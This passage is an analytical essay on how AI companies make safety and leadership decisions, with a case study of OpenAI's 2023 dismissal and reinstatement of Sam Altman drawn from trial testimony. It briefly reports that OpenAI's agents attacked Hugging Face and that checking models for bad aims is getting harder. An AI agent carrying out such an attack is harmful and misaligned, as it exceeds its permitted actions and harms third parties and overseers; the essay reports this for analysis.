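Of the conditions that let timing decide, the one that best fits AI companies is unclear technology, which means that an organisation doesn't fully understand how its own processes work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI companies do not fully understand their own models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares making a model to growing it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety work, wrote in September 2026 that checking models for bad aims was "starting to get really hard". The outside investigators who examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had so much evidence to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. If nobody can show that a safety problem has gone away, solving it takes a lot of effort, and people are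 more tempted to move it to another meeting.

The companies understand other parts of their work better than safety. According to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, organizations are known to fail when leaders impose technical decisions that experiments do not support, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear to avoid this by letting information come up from the staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, writes in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the best ideas there "do tend to win". If so, argument settles many decisions there. But a team can often test a research or product idea, while a safeguard against a rare disaster may show no results for years.

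OpenAI's staff changed quickly enough to suggest fluid participation. Willison (2025), in *15th July 2025*, notes that the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in the year or so that French-Owen worked there, which put French-Owen in the top 30% by length of service. Futurism's *Moved Fast and Broke Things* quotes French-Owen as saying that nearly all the leaders were doing drastically different jobs from two or three years before. A newcomer may not know that a colleague raised a problem last year, or what came of it. But this evidence is one former employee's account of growth and job changes at one company, and it doesn't show who took part in release decisions. The written rules at OpenAI and Anthropic name a few officers who must take part in them.

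Problematic preferences are harder to judge. Anthropic's directors must balance a public purpose against profit without any rule for ranking them, so they have to work out much of the balance case by case. French-Owen was told when he joined OpenAI that it had no roadmap for the next quarter, though it later made one. But a company can lack a plan and still have a clear goal. It can be quite sure that it wants the most capable model without knowing which research will produce it.

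A strong chief executive is the biggest departure from the model. No one in the 1972 simulation can order a problem to stay where it is, whereas a chief executive can refuse to approve a release until the testers have their answer. That power works only on problems the chief executive has time for. Glynn and colleagues studied this with the mathematics of queues, in which problems arrive at random and people take varying amounts of time to solve them. In their simplest case, with one problem solver, the average time from a problem's arrival to its solution is

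1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of problems the person can solve in a month and λ is the number that arrive. An executive who can handle 10 problems a month takes half a month on average when 8 arrive, and two months when 9.5 arrive. About 19% more problems means four times the delay. Glynn and colleagues found that requiring a manager's approval also made solution times more variable. The organisation can shorten the queue by dropping problems that have waited too long, but then it solves fewer of them.

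The original simulation has no deadlines, so a choice stays open until people have put in enough effort or the run ends. A launch date can make flight more likely, because the quickest way to meet it is to defer an unsolved problem to the next version. It can also focus everyone's effort on one choice, which helps solve problems. Which happens probably depends on whether the rules allow a launch while the problem is unsolved.

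Capability thresholds are supposed to forbid such a launch. A threshold ties a dangerous test result to the release decision, much as the simulation's most restrictive arrangement ties each problem to one choice. The simulated organisations solved problems in 58% of their choices under that arrangement and 26% when problems could move to any choice. The exact gap is doubtful, but when people cannot move a problem to another choice, they have to solve it or leave the choice unmade. A threshold works this way only if the staff who interpret the tests cannot reclassify the problem.

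### Proposals that wait for a crisis

If the model is right, crises will lead companies to adopt many safety measures that somebody had already prepared. For example, an engineer might argue for a year that test machines should have no internet access, while managers agree in principle but never find time to make the change. If a contractor then leaks some salary records and the board calls an urgent meeting on security, the company might adopt the engineer's plan because it is the only one on paper, even though it would not have prevented the leak.

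Levine's *in defense of institutions as “garbage cans”* describes a similar pattern at an imaginary university, where people keep proposing their favourite ideas and changing the reasons for them. John Kingdon used the garbage can model in 1984 to explain how a brief "policy window" can put an issue on the agenda of the US Congress.

In Cyert and March's problemistic search, an organisation looks for a remedy in response to a failure, so the remedy should be new and fit the problem. In the garbage can model, the remedy existed before the crisis and may fit it badly. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security after its agents attacked Hugging Face. That remedy closely matches the crisis, which supports the problemistic search explanation, unless someone at OpenAI had already drafted the measures and was waiting for a chance to introduce them. A leadership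 crisis, such as OpenAI's in November 2023, could also create an opportunity to introduce plans that have little to do with its cause.

On this account, the quality of a technical safety argument still matters because it helps determine which plans people have ready and can defend when an opportunity comes, but it has much less influence over when that happens. The prediction would be wrong if companies' internal records showed that they usually wrote their safeguards after a crisis, to address its cause, and that proposals already in circulation did no better than new ones.

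## How can an outsider tell what decided a case?

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal records, so they usually have to start from the reason the company gave. Suppose an AI company delays a model by three weeks and says its testers need to check whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The testers may have persuaded the chief executive. Or the sales team, which wasn't ready to launch, may have backed the testers because a safety delay looks better than a late product. The company would give the same explanation in either case.

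A good argument can win support for a decision, but people who already want a particular outcome also look for arguments that will win them allies. Langley (1991), in *Formal analysis and strategic decision making*, studied three organisations and concluded that formal analysis and the dealings between people with different opinions and authority are "inextricably linked". Someone who cannot just give an order may need a study to convince colleagues. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”* adds that conflict and uncertainty lead people to produce more analysis, which sometimes has little effect on the decision. A large file of test results may therefore show only that people disagreed.

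### Measuring analysis and politics

In *The Relationship Between Procedural Rationality and Political-Behavior in Strategic Decision-Making*, Dean and Sharfman (1993) tried to measure analysis and politics separately by interviewing several people about each of 61 strategic decisions in 24 companies. They measured procedural rationality, which is roughly how far managers gathered relevant information and relied on analysing it, and political behaviour, such as pursuing hidden agendas. They found that the two were independent, so an outsider can't infer how political a decision was from how much analysis managers did. An outsider with proof that an AI company tested a model carefully therefore can't rule out that a coalition made the decision, or conclude from proof of lobbying that everyone ignored the tests.

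The way managers make decisions seems to affect how well those decisions turn out. Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does Decision-Process Matter*, followed 52 decisions in 24 companies, controlling for how favourable the business environment was and how managers carried out the decisions. Decisions tended to be more successful when they involved more analysis and less politics. Shepherd, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2019), in *Political Behavior Does Not (always) Undermine Strategic Decision-Making*, found a similar effect of politics in 117 decisions at British firms with 50 to 500 employees. One senior manager rated how political each decision had been, and a second separately rated its quality. More political decisions had lower quality ratings (a regression coefficient of −0.26, p = 0.01), though the difference was smaller in teams that shared power. But both studies measured success from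 the company's point of view, so a dangerous launch could still count as a success.

Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, looked more closely at fewer companies. In 1984 and 1985 they interviewed every member of the top team at eight microcomputer firms near San Francisco and reconstructed one major decision at each. The industry is a better comparison for AI than most because it was changing so fast that information was often wrong or out of date. They counted as politics only the often covert things executives do to gain influence, such as lobbying in private, withholding information and controlling the agenda. They did not count open arguments in meetings, even heated ones.

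In the table, the power and alliance scores run from 0 to 10. The alliance score measures how often executives had to join forces to push a proposal through. A conflict rank of 1 marks the team that disagreed most. The firms' names are pseudonyms.

| Firm | Chief executive's power | Lead over next executive | Alliance score | Conflict rank | Stable coalitions | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
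| First | 9.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 3 | 3 | No change in sales |
| Alpha | 9.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6 | 2 | Sales fell 1%, profitability rose |
| Cowboy | 9.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 2 | 2 | Closed |
| Neutron | 9.1 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 5 | 1 | Went bankrupt |
| Omicron | 8.4 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 8 | 1 | Sales rose 50% |
| Promise | 8.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7 | 0 | Sales rose 500%, losses shrank |
| Forefront | 8.3 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4 | 0 | Went public |
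| Zap | 7.5 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 1 | 0 | Sales rose 50%, went public |

Executives engaged in politics most at the four firms with the most dominant chief executives. Conflict alone did not lead to politics. Zap's executives disagreed more than those at any other firm, but they argued in meetings and then let the chief executive decide. A public dispute at an AI company is therefore poor evidence that politics determined the decision.

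The coalitions also had little to do with the issues. Executives allied with people of a similar age, or people from the next office or a previous job, and they kept the same allies from one decision to the next. At the company First, every executive opposed the chairman's plan to change the company's name, but the heads of marketing and finance lobbied against it separately because neither knew what the other thought. An outsider who infers a coalition from shared opinions could easily get it wrong. Looking at who habitually worked together and who learned of the decision late is probably better.

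Eisenhardt and Bourgeois studied only eight firms and drew their theory from the same firms that illustrate it. The link with performance may also run both ways, since Neutron was already weak when it hired a chief executive to take charge.

### Three explanations of one crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade instead of an air strike. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) explains that choice in three ways. The rational actor model treats the government as one person weighing options, so it explains the blockade as a firm response that left the Soviet Union room to back down. The organisational process model explains the choice by what large organisations are prepared to do. The Air Force had planned for a massive attack, so the small, precise strike that some advisers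 wanted seemed unavailable. The governmental politics model explains the choice as the result of bargaining, in which the advisers Kennedy trusted most came to support the blockade.

All three accounts can be true at once, because one explains why a blockade was attractive, another why a strike was not, and the third how enough people came to agree. Allison's approach is useful for studying AI companies because it forces an investigator to look for facts that a favourite explanation leaves out, but it is less good at choosing between explanations. In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Bendor and Hammond examined the logic of the three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book does not explain the crisis. Eisenhardt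 and Bourgeois cite the crisis, as Allison describes it, as an example of a decision with little politics, since the advisers disagreed openly and with full information.

### Four tests

An investigator choosing between two explanations needs facts that would be likely under one and unlikely under the other. Nobody can rerun a decision with different test results or different people, but sometimes the test results change while the people stay the same, or the reverse. Two of the four tests below use such changes. The other two look at what the company gave up and what it did to its own rules.

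**Did the company act against its commercial interest?** If a company gives a safety reason for doing what would have made it the most money anyway, the reason explains very little. A costly decision is more informative because it rules out the simplest commercial motive. But it can be hard to work out what the commercial interest was. Suppose a delay costs $300 million in sales but cuts the chance of losing $40 billion to lawsuits and departing customers by one percentage point. The expected saving is 0.01 × $40 billion = $400 million, so a company that cared only about money would also wait. Even a real sacrifice doesn't show that a safety argument decided the case, because managers might have feared that their safety researchers would quit. A company can also make a profitable decision because of a sincere safety argument.

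When the same people change a decision after seeing new evidence, that is about the best evidence an outsider can hope for that an argument mattered. For example, two officers might approve a release on Monday, see a bad test result on Tuesday and withdraw their approval on Wednesday. The case is stronger if they had badly wanted to launch. It is weaker if a newspaper published the result on the same day, since they may have been reacting to the publicity. They may also have ordered the test because they already wanted a reason to wait. If the decision stays the same after new evidence, the evidence may not have been strong enough to change a reasonable person's mind.

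**Did the decision change when the people changed and the evidence did not?** If a new chief executive releases a model that the last one held back, on the same test results, a coalition is the more likely explanation. But newcomers also bring knowledge and judgement, and may interpret the same results better. The decision can also cause the departure. A head of safety who loses an argument about a launch may resign before it takes place, making it look as though the resignation allowed the launch. If nothing changes after new people arrive, that doesn't prove much either, at least at first. At Omicron, an old alliance was still in place months after a new chief executive had arrived and politics had declined.

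A related clue is that someone waited to act until the right people were in place. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and waited until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. That helps explain the timing of the attempt, but not why Sutskever wanted Altman removed. If a decision changes while the people and the evidence stay the same, timing or outside pressure is the more likely cause.

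**Did the company alter a rule shortly before it would have applied?** Suppose a company must halt development if a model scores 50 on a test of dangerous abilities. An early version scores 48, and a week later the company raises the limit to 60. The old rule did not bind the people who could rewrite it, and they may have decided to continue development before they changed the rule. But companies also learn the most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, so honest corrections tend to come then too. It helps to know whether the company published the score under the old rule, and whether anyone had proposed the change before seeing the result. Outsiders usually know when a company published a new rule, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done several times, but not when its staff first expected the old one to cause trouble. Looking for late changes also misses a company that loosens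 its rules years in advance.

All four tests assume there was a single decision to explain. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, doubt that there usually is one, and compare tracing a decision back into an organisation to tracing a wave back into the ocean. For example, an order for computing power may have partly settled a release two years before anyone voted on it. The tests therefore work best on acts with a clear date, such as a dismissal, a launch or a change to a written rule.

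### How far to trust each kind of source

The tests are only as reliable as the facts used in them. The grades below are judgements based on how people produce each kind of source, not on a study of its accuracy.

| Source | Reliability on what happened | Reliability on why | Likely bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securities filings | High | Low | Lawyers write them to limit liability, so they list every risk and rarely describe an internal argument |
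| Sworn testimony | High for what the witness did or saw | Medium | Witnesses forget, and protect their reputations and money; lawyers choose the questions |
| Company reports | Medium to high | Low | The company selects the tests and incidents and presents its choices as principled |
| Leaks | High for genuine documents, low for anonymous remarks | Medium | The leaker picks what helps one side |
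| Memoirs | Medium | Low to medium | Authors write with hindsight and put themselves at the centre |
| Resignation letters | Medium | High for why the writer left, low for why the company acted | The writer has often lost an argument, and a contract may forbid criticism |

The main reason to rank these sources highly on facts is that a false statement under oath or in a filing can bring legal penalties. But an oath does not make a witness better informed. Sutskever admitted that some of the accusations in a memo to OpenAI's directors came second-hand from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked them with the other people involved. If both of them repeat such a claim, it still has only one source. Sutskever also had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying the legal fees.

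A statement deserves more weight when it hurts the person or company making it. A company is more believable when it reports that a safeguard failed than when it praises the safeguard, although it may be admitting a small failure so that it can avoid discussing a larger one.

Documents from the time are usually better evidence than recollections. Langley and colleagues cite the researcher Charles Schwenk's warning that people interviewed afterwards may remember events as more logical and orderly than they were, which would make arguments look more important than they had been. Memoirs can also be deliberately incomplete. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, admitted in 1989 that he had cut evidence of a secret deal over American missiles in Turkey. Even a candid insider may not know what decided a case. Langley and colleagues quote President Kennedy's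 remark that the essence of a decision is often impenetrable "to the decider himself".

### Which cases become public

Quiet agreement rarely leads to a lawsuit, a leak or an angry resignation. Suppose argument settles 80 of a company's 100 safety decisions and coalitions settle the other 20. If 5% of the first group and 50% of the second become public, outsiders will see 4 decisions settled by argument and 10 settled by coalitions, so coalitions will appear to settle 71% of decisions instead of 20%.

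Companies create the opposite bias by publicising the occasions when they were careful. A company has much more reason to announce that it held back a dangerous model than that it released one after a short meeting in which nobody objected. Both kinds of publicity leave out routine decisions, including those where a danger went unnoticed because nobody tested for it.

Sutskever testified because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, and much of what outsiders know about who controls Anthropic comes from the filings for its share sale in November 2026. Google DeepMind has had no comparable trial and no share sale of its own, so its smaller number of known disputes is weak evidence that its managers disagree less.

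## Why was OpenAI's chief executive dismissed and reinstated within five days?

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following week. Outsiders know more about this decision than about almost any other at a frontier AI company, because most of the people involved testified under oath in 2025 and 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not establish whose account of the dismissal is right.

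The testimony suggests that four directors dismissed Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, and that they had the votes because several other directors had recently left the board. He was reinstated because almost all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Safety mattered in the dismissal mainly because it made it riskier to keep a chief executive whom the directors could not trust.

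### Who usually brings down a chief executive

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a chief executive's power lasts. One view is that it becomes entrenched, because someone who holds the job for years can choose directors and reward allies. Another is that it circulates, because colleagues challenge the chief executive and the skills that once suited the company go out of date. In a 1994 study of large US industrial corporations between 1960 and 1990, William Ocasio found evidence that power circulates.

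In 2002 Wei Shen and Albert Cannella studied dismissals of chief executives who were replaced by insiders, in a sample of 387 large US corporations. They concluded that other senior executives frequently play an important role in these dismissals. They thought it mattered, among other things, how long the chief executive had served, how many other executives sat on the board and how much of the company senior executives owned. OpenAI fits this pattern quite well. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sat on the board and voted for the dismissal. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, supplied much of the evidence and became interim chief executive.

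Allies on the board can protect a chief executive. Jihae You, Taekjin Shin and Yunhyung Chung studied the boards of S&P 500 companies from 1998 to 2018, in research that the Strategic Management Society summarised in 2023. They looked for groups of directors who resembled the chief executive in traits such as age, race, gender or background. A powerful group made dismissal less likely, especially when the company's results were getting worse. Groups without much power made no significant difference.

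Company performance also matters. In *Three Essays on Structural Power in Corporate Governance*, Del Sordo examined whether poor performance is a necessary condition for dismissing a chief executive, using S&P 1500 firms from 2000 to 2021. Boards typically dismissed a chief executive only when total shareholder return (dividends plus the change in the share price) was in the bottom half of the range. There was little evidence that a low return on assets, an accounting measure, was necessary.

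OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit, and their duty was to its mission. A board working for shareholders would have had little reason to dismiss Altman in 2023, because ChatGPT had been a huge success and investors were keen to buy in.

Statistics on CEO dismissals can be unreliable because companies often describe forced departures as voluntary. Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, compared three earlier datasets and found correlations of only 0.43 to 0.62 between their classifications, where 1 would mean full agreement. OpenAI's board made clear that it had dismissed Altman but gave the public only a vague reason.

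### How four votes became a majority

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, for different reasons, and nobody replaced them. This reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. The table shows what the remaining six members did and what happened to them.

| Director | Position | The vote to dismiss Altman | After the settlement |
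| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and his seat | Chief executive again; back on the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | Lost his seat | President again, without a seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | In favour | Lost his seat |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent | In favour | Kept his seat |
| Helen Toner | Independent | In favour | Resigned |
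| Tasha McCauley | Independent | In favour | Resigned |

The board had three independent directors and three executives: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Assuming that Altman and Brockman would have voted against the dismissal, it needed the votes of Sutskever and all three independent directors.

In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and said that at one point he had supported removing her or asking her to leave. About a month after the article appeared, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman. If a friend of Altman's had replaced Toner, only three of the six directors would have voted for dismissal.

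According to Toner's testimony, the process began when Sutskever confided concerns about Altman. After several conversations, the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. In response, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

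Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The secrecy protected the plan, but Altman had no chance to answer the accusations before the directors relied on them.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who had been unhappy for some time. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints that she wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman. She complained of "constant panic" over projects and people, and wrote that Altman cared about reaching $100 million in revenue but not about how the company got there. She wrote the list two months before ChatGPT came out, so she cannot have made up the complaints later to justify the dismissal.

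The memo relied heavily on Murati. She supplied a claim about why Altman had left an earlier job, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it, nor did he speak to a colleague who had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati. When a lawyer asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other people at OpenAI, but he did not know whether they had. By the time of his deposition, he thought second-hand knowledge should lead to "further investigation". He also said the process had been rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience. But he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so the rushed parts were checking the evidence and preparing for what would follow.

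### From the vote to the settlement

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and announced it the next day. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They named Murati interim chief executive and seem to have expected her to explain the decision to staff.

Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" and had no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had been a significant factor in the dismissal. Murati apparently told the board that she would stay on as interim chief executive only if it could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati herself was best placed to do that. She said Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and didn't realize that her own actions would shape them.

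Murati gave a different account. According to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart. The directors may have heard her complaints about Altman and wrongly assumed that she wanted him dismissed.

The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense for a nonprofit whose purpose is to benefit humanity, since humanity could in some circumstances be better off without the company. Sutskever agreed that this was possible but thought the answer at that point was "definitely" no.

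The four directors had agreed to remove Altman but disagreed about what should happen next. That weekend they also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had suggested it. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

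On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video company Twitch, and repeated that it stood by its decision. By then Murati was working to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one of them she told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do.)

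Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made it much easier for OpenAI's employees to quit by offering to hire all of them to work under Altman. More than 750 signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board gave way, and Murati signed first. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), puts the total staff at about 770, so roughly 97% signed.

Sutskever signed too. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever said he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. On Monday morning Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning, citing Sutskever's signature as her reason for thinking so.

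Within five days of the announcement, the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned, Toner and McCauley left, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on a new board. Taylor and Summers then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or security. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

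### How much of it was about safety?

The deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body, reviewed certain models before release. In 2023 a dispute arose over whether it had to review GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a review was unnecessary. Murati asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and got a different answer. She testified that Altman's statement was untrue and that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

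At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This conflicts with the account of Murati, who is the better source because she says she arranged the review herself. Sutskever's memo had included the dispute under a heading about Altman lying to Murati. In his deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and he realised in hindsight that he had never known whether Altman was for or against one.

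This leaves a narrower accusation, that Altman may have misreported a legal opinion in a way that would have let a model skip a safety check. Murati knew firsthand what each man had told her, but not what the lawyers had told Altman. A misunderstanding between Altman and the lawyers could have looked much the same to her, though she did not believe there had been one.

In an earlier case, Microsoft did release a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified about the release at the trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but wanted the company to get into the habit of following its safety procedures before models became more powerful. Microsoft ran the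 test, so how much it counts against Altman depends on what he knew and what he told the directors.

The directors had other reasons to doubt what they heard about safety reviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey's account of a board discussion in winter 2022. Hagey writes that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but that when Toner asked for proof, she found it had approved only one.

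They also complained about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media former director testifies*. Zilis, then a director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that nobody had told it beforehand. Neither is reported as saying that ChatGPT was unsafe to release.

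In these complaints, the directors were worried about whether they could oversee the company, not making a technical safety argument about what a model could or would do. McCauley explained that the board was supposed to supervise the business on behalf of a nonprofit, and could do so only if it could trust the information it received. If Altman might misstate whether a model had passed a review, the directors could not rely on him when a dangerous model came along.

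The stakes made that worry more serious. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors read the memos as proof that Altman, whose job entrusted him with humanity's future, could not be trusted. Directors of an accounting software company might have tolerated the same behaviour or asked for a better reporting system.

Other complaints had little to do with safety. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of telling him and another senior researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also wrote that Dario Amodei, while still at OpenAI, had wanted to run all its research and have Brockman dismissed. Sutskever thought these demands unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

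Murati described her own criticism of Altman as "completely management related". She said that he told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he undermined her. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a long pause before Murati answered "not always" when asked whether Altman had been honest with her by autumn 2023.

WilmerHale concluded that product safety was not the cause. That fits this evidence if it means that the directors were not reacting to a dangerous model, but safety did have something to do with their loss of trust. Three of the directors' examples concerned safety reviews, and McCauley expected the stakes for safety to get "a lot higher".

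### Was the board right?

The board's best argument is that it did its job. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert for Musk that a nonprofit's board should dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Schizer had earned at least $300,000 from the case and based his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers supplied, but his general point is hard to dispute. Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, and a board that waits for one decisive lie may never act against a chief executive who misleads it in small ways.

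The complaints also came from people in different positions. Toner and McCauley saw how Altman dealt with the board, while Sutskever and Murati worked with him every day. McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed, which would be serious if true because it concerned who sat on the board. However, Sutskever relied on Murati for information, so the four were not all independent witnesses.

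Altman rejected the accusations at the trial and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him deceptive. His defenders can point out that the directors relied on a one-sided file and apparently did not put its claims to the people it named. They can add that GPT-4 Turbo went through its review, and that Murati, whose complaints made up much of the memo, did not want him dismissed.

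Some of what Sutskever called lying could have been a reluctance to disappoint people. TechCrunch describes the executives' complaint as being about a "conflict-averse management style". A manager who tells two rivals that each will get what they want may be trying to avoid an argument rather than to deceive them. That would weaken the case that Altman was dishonest, but the directors still would not have known which of his statements to rely on.

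Many employees wanted Altman back because, as they wrote in their letter, the board's conduct had jeopardised their work and undermined the company's mission. They had heard only that Altman was not candid, with no examples, and did not know how much of the evidence had come from Murati, whose name headed their letter. Even Campbell, who worried that OpenAI was becoming too commercial, thought at the time that Altman's return was the best way to stop the company from falling apart.

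OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. When the board dismissed Altman, they were waiting for a tender offer, in which investors would buy some of their shares. Suppose an engineer could sell $2 million of shares, and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returned and a 10% chance if he did not. Altman's return would then raise the engineer's expected proceeds by (0.9 − 0.1) × $2 million = $1.6 million, whether or not Altman had been candid with the board.

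Social pressure probably also added signatures to the letter. Once most of a team has signed, anyone who refuses has to explain why and may soon have few colleagues left. The letter is strong evidence that the staff would not accept the board's decision, but weak evidence that they had considered the accusations against Altman and found them false.

On this evidence, the directors had good reason to investigate Altman, and probably enough to lose confidence in him, but they handled the dismissal badly. They could have hired a law firm before the vote, as their successors did after it, although an investigation might have alerted Altman and given him time to win over another director. They could also have made sure that Murati would defend the decision before they appointed her interim chief executive.

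### What decided the dismissal, and what decided the reversal?

The dismissal went against OpenAI's commercial interest. It put the share sale at risk and angered Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year. Sutskever also had shares to lose, though he testified that he was not worried about them. The four directors were therefore unlikely to be after money, which fits their claim that they acted for the mission. Personal motives, such as Sutskever's resentment at how Altman had treated him, remain possible.

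New evidence about Altman's honesty, rather than about an AI model, seems to have swayed the independent directors. Toner testified that what Sutskever and Murati told them had materially advanced the board's own concerns. Sutskever had already made up his mind and used the screenshots to persuade the others.

But the argument for dismissing Altman could not have succeeded a year earlier, when the board had more members. The directors had known since late 2022 that they had not been told about ChatGPT in advance, and had dismissed no one. Sutskever had also held back, because he did not expect to win. Three directors then left in 2023, for reasons that no one has shown to be related to Altman's candour. Without those departures, four votes would not have been enough to dismiss him.

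A coalition therefore best explains the dismissal, and chance explains its timing. Sutskever had a proposal ready and was waiting for an occasion to use it, which fits the garbage can model, where solutions can exist before the occasions for using them. The result also fits Ocasio's idea that power circulates and Shen and Cannella's finding about senior executives. It fits You, Shin and Chung's research on allies less closely, because nobody has measured how much the departed directors resembled Altman or how much power they had.

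Nobody seems to have changed a safety rule, though such a change would have been another clue. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether an existing rule applied, and Murati settled it by having the review done.

The reversal has a different explanation, because Sutskever and Murati both acted on the likely consequences of the dismissal rather than the reasons for it. Sutskever changed sides within three days because he had learned that the staff would leave. Nothing in his testimony suggests that he had learned anything new about Altman's honesty. Murati worked to bring Altman back, but she still stood by her criticisms of him in 2026.

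Resource dependence theory predicts this outcome, because it holds that those who supply what an organisation cannot do without gain influence over it. OpenAI needed skilled staff, money and computing power to train and run its models. The staff controlled their own labour, and Microsoft supplied much of the money and computing power. The directors had the legal right to choose a chief executive, but this gave them little power if the staff would not work for the person they chose. Although they held a majority of the board, they were not what Cyert and March call the dominant coalition.

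The people who brought Altman back could disagree about him because his return served all their aims. Some admired him, some wanted to sell their shares, and some feared for the company's research. Microsoft wanted to protect its investment. Murati texted Nadella that she was worried about losing researchers to Google DeepMind and Musk. The directors, by contrast, had only one demand in common, and Sutskever abandoned it when he signed the letter.

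Microsoft's offer probably made the biggest difference. It let hundreds of employees threaten to leave together for an employer that could pay them and already had the computers they needed. Otherwise they would have had to look for jobs separately, and many might have waited to see how Shear performed. If the directors held firm after the offer, Altman would continue OpenAI's work on AGI at Microsoft, with most of the same staff and without a nonprofit board above him.

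## Do legal structures meant to protect a mission survive the need for capital?

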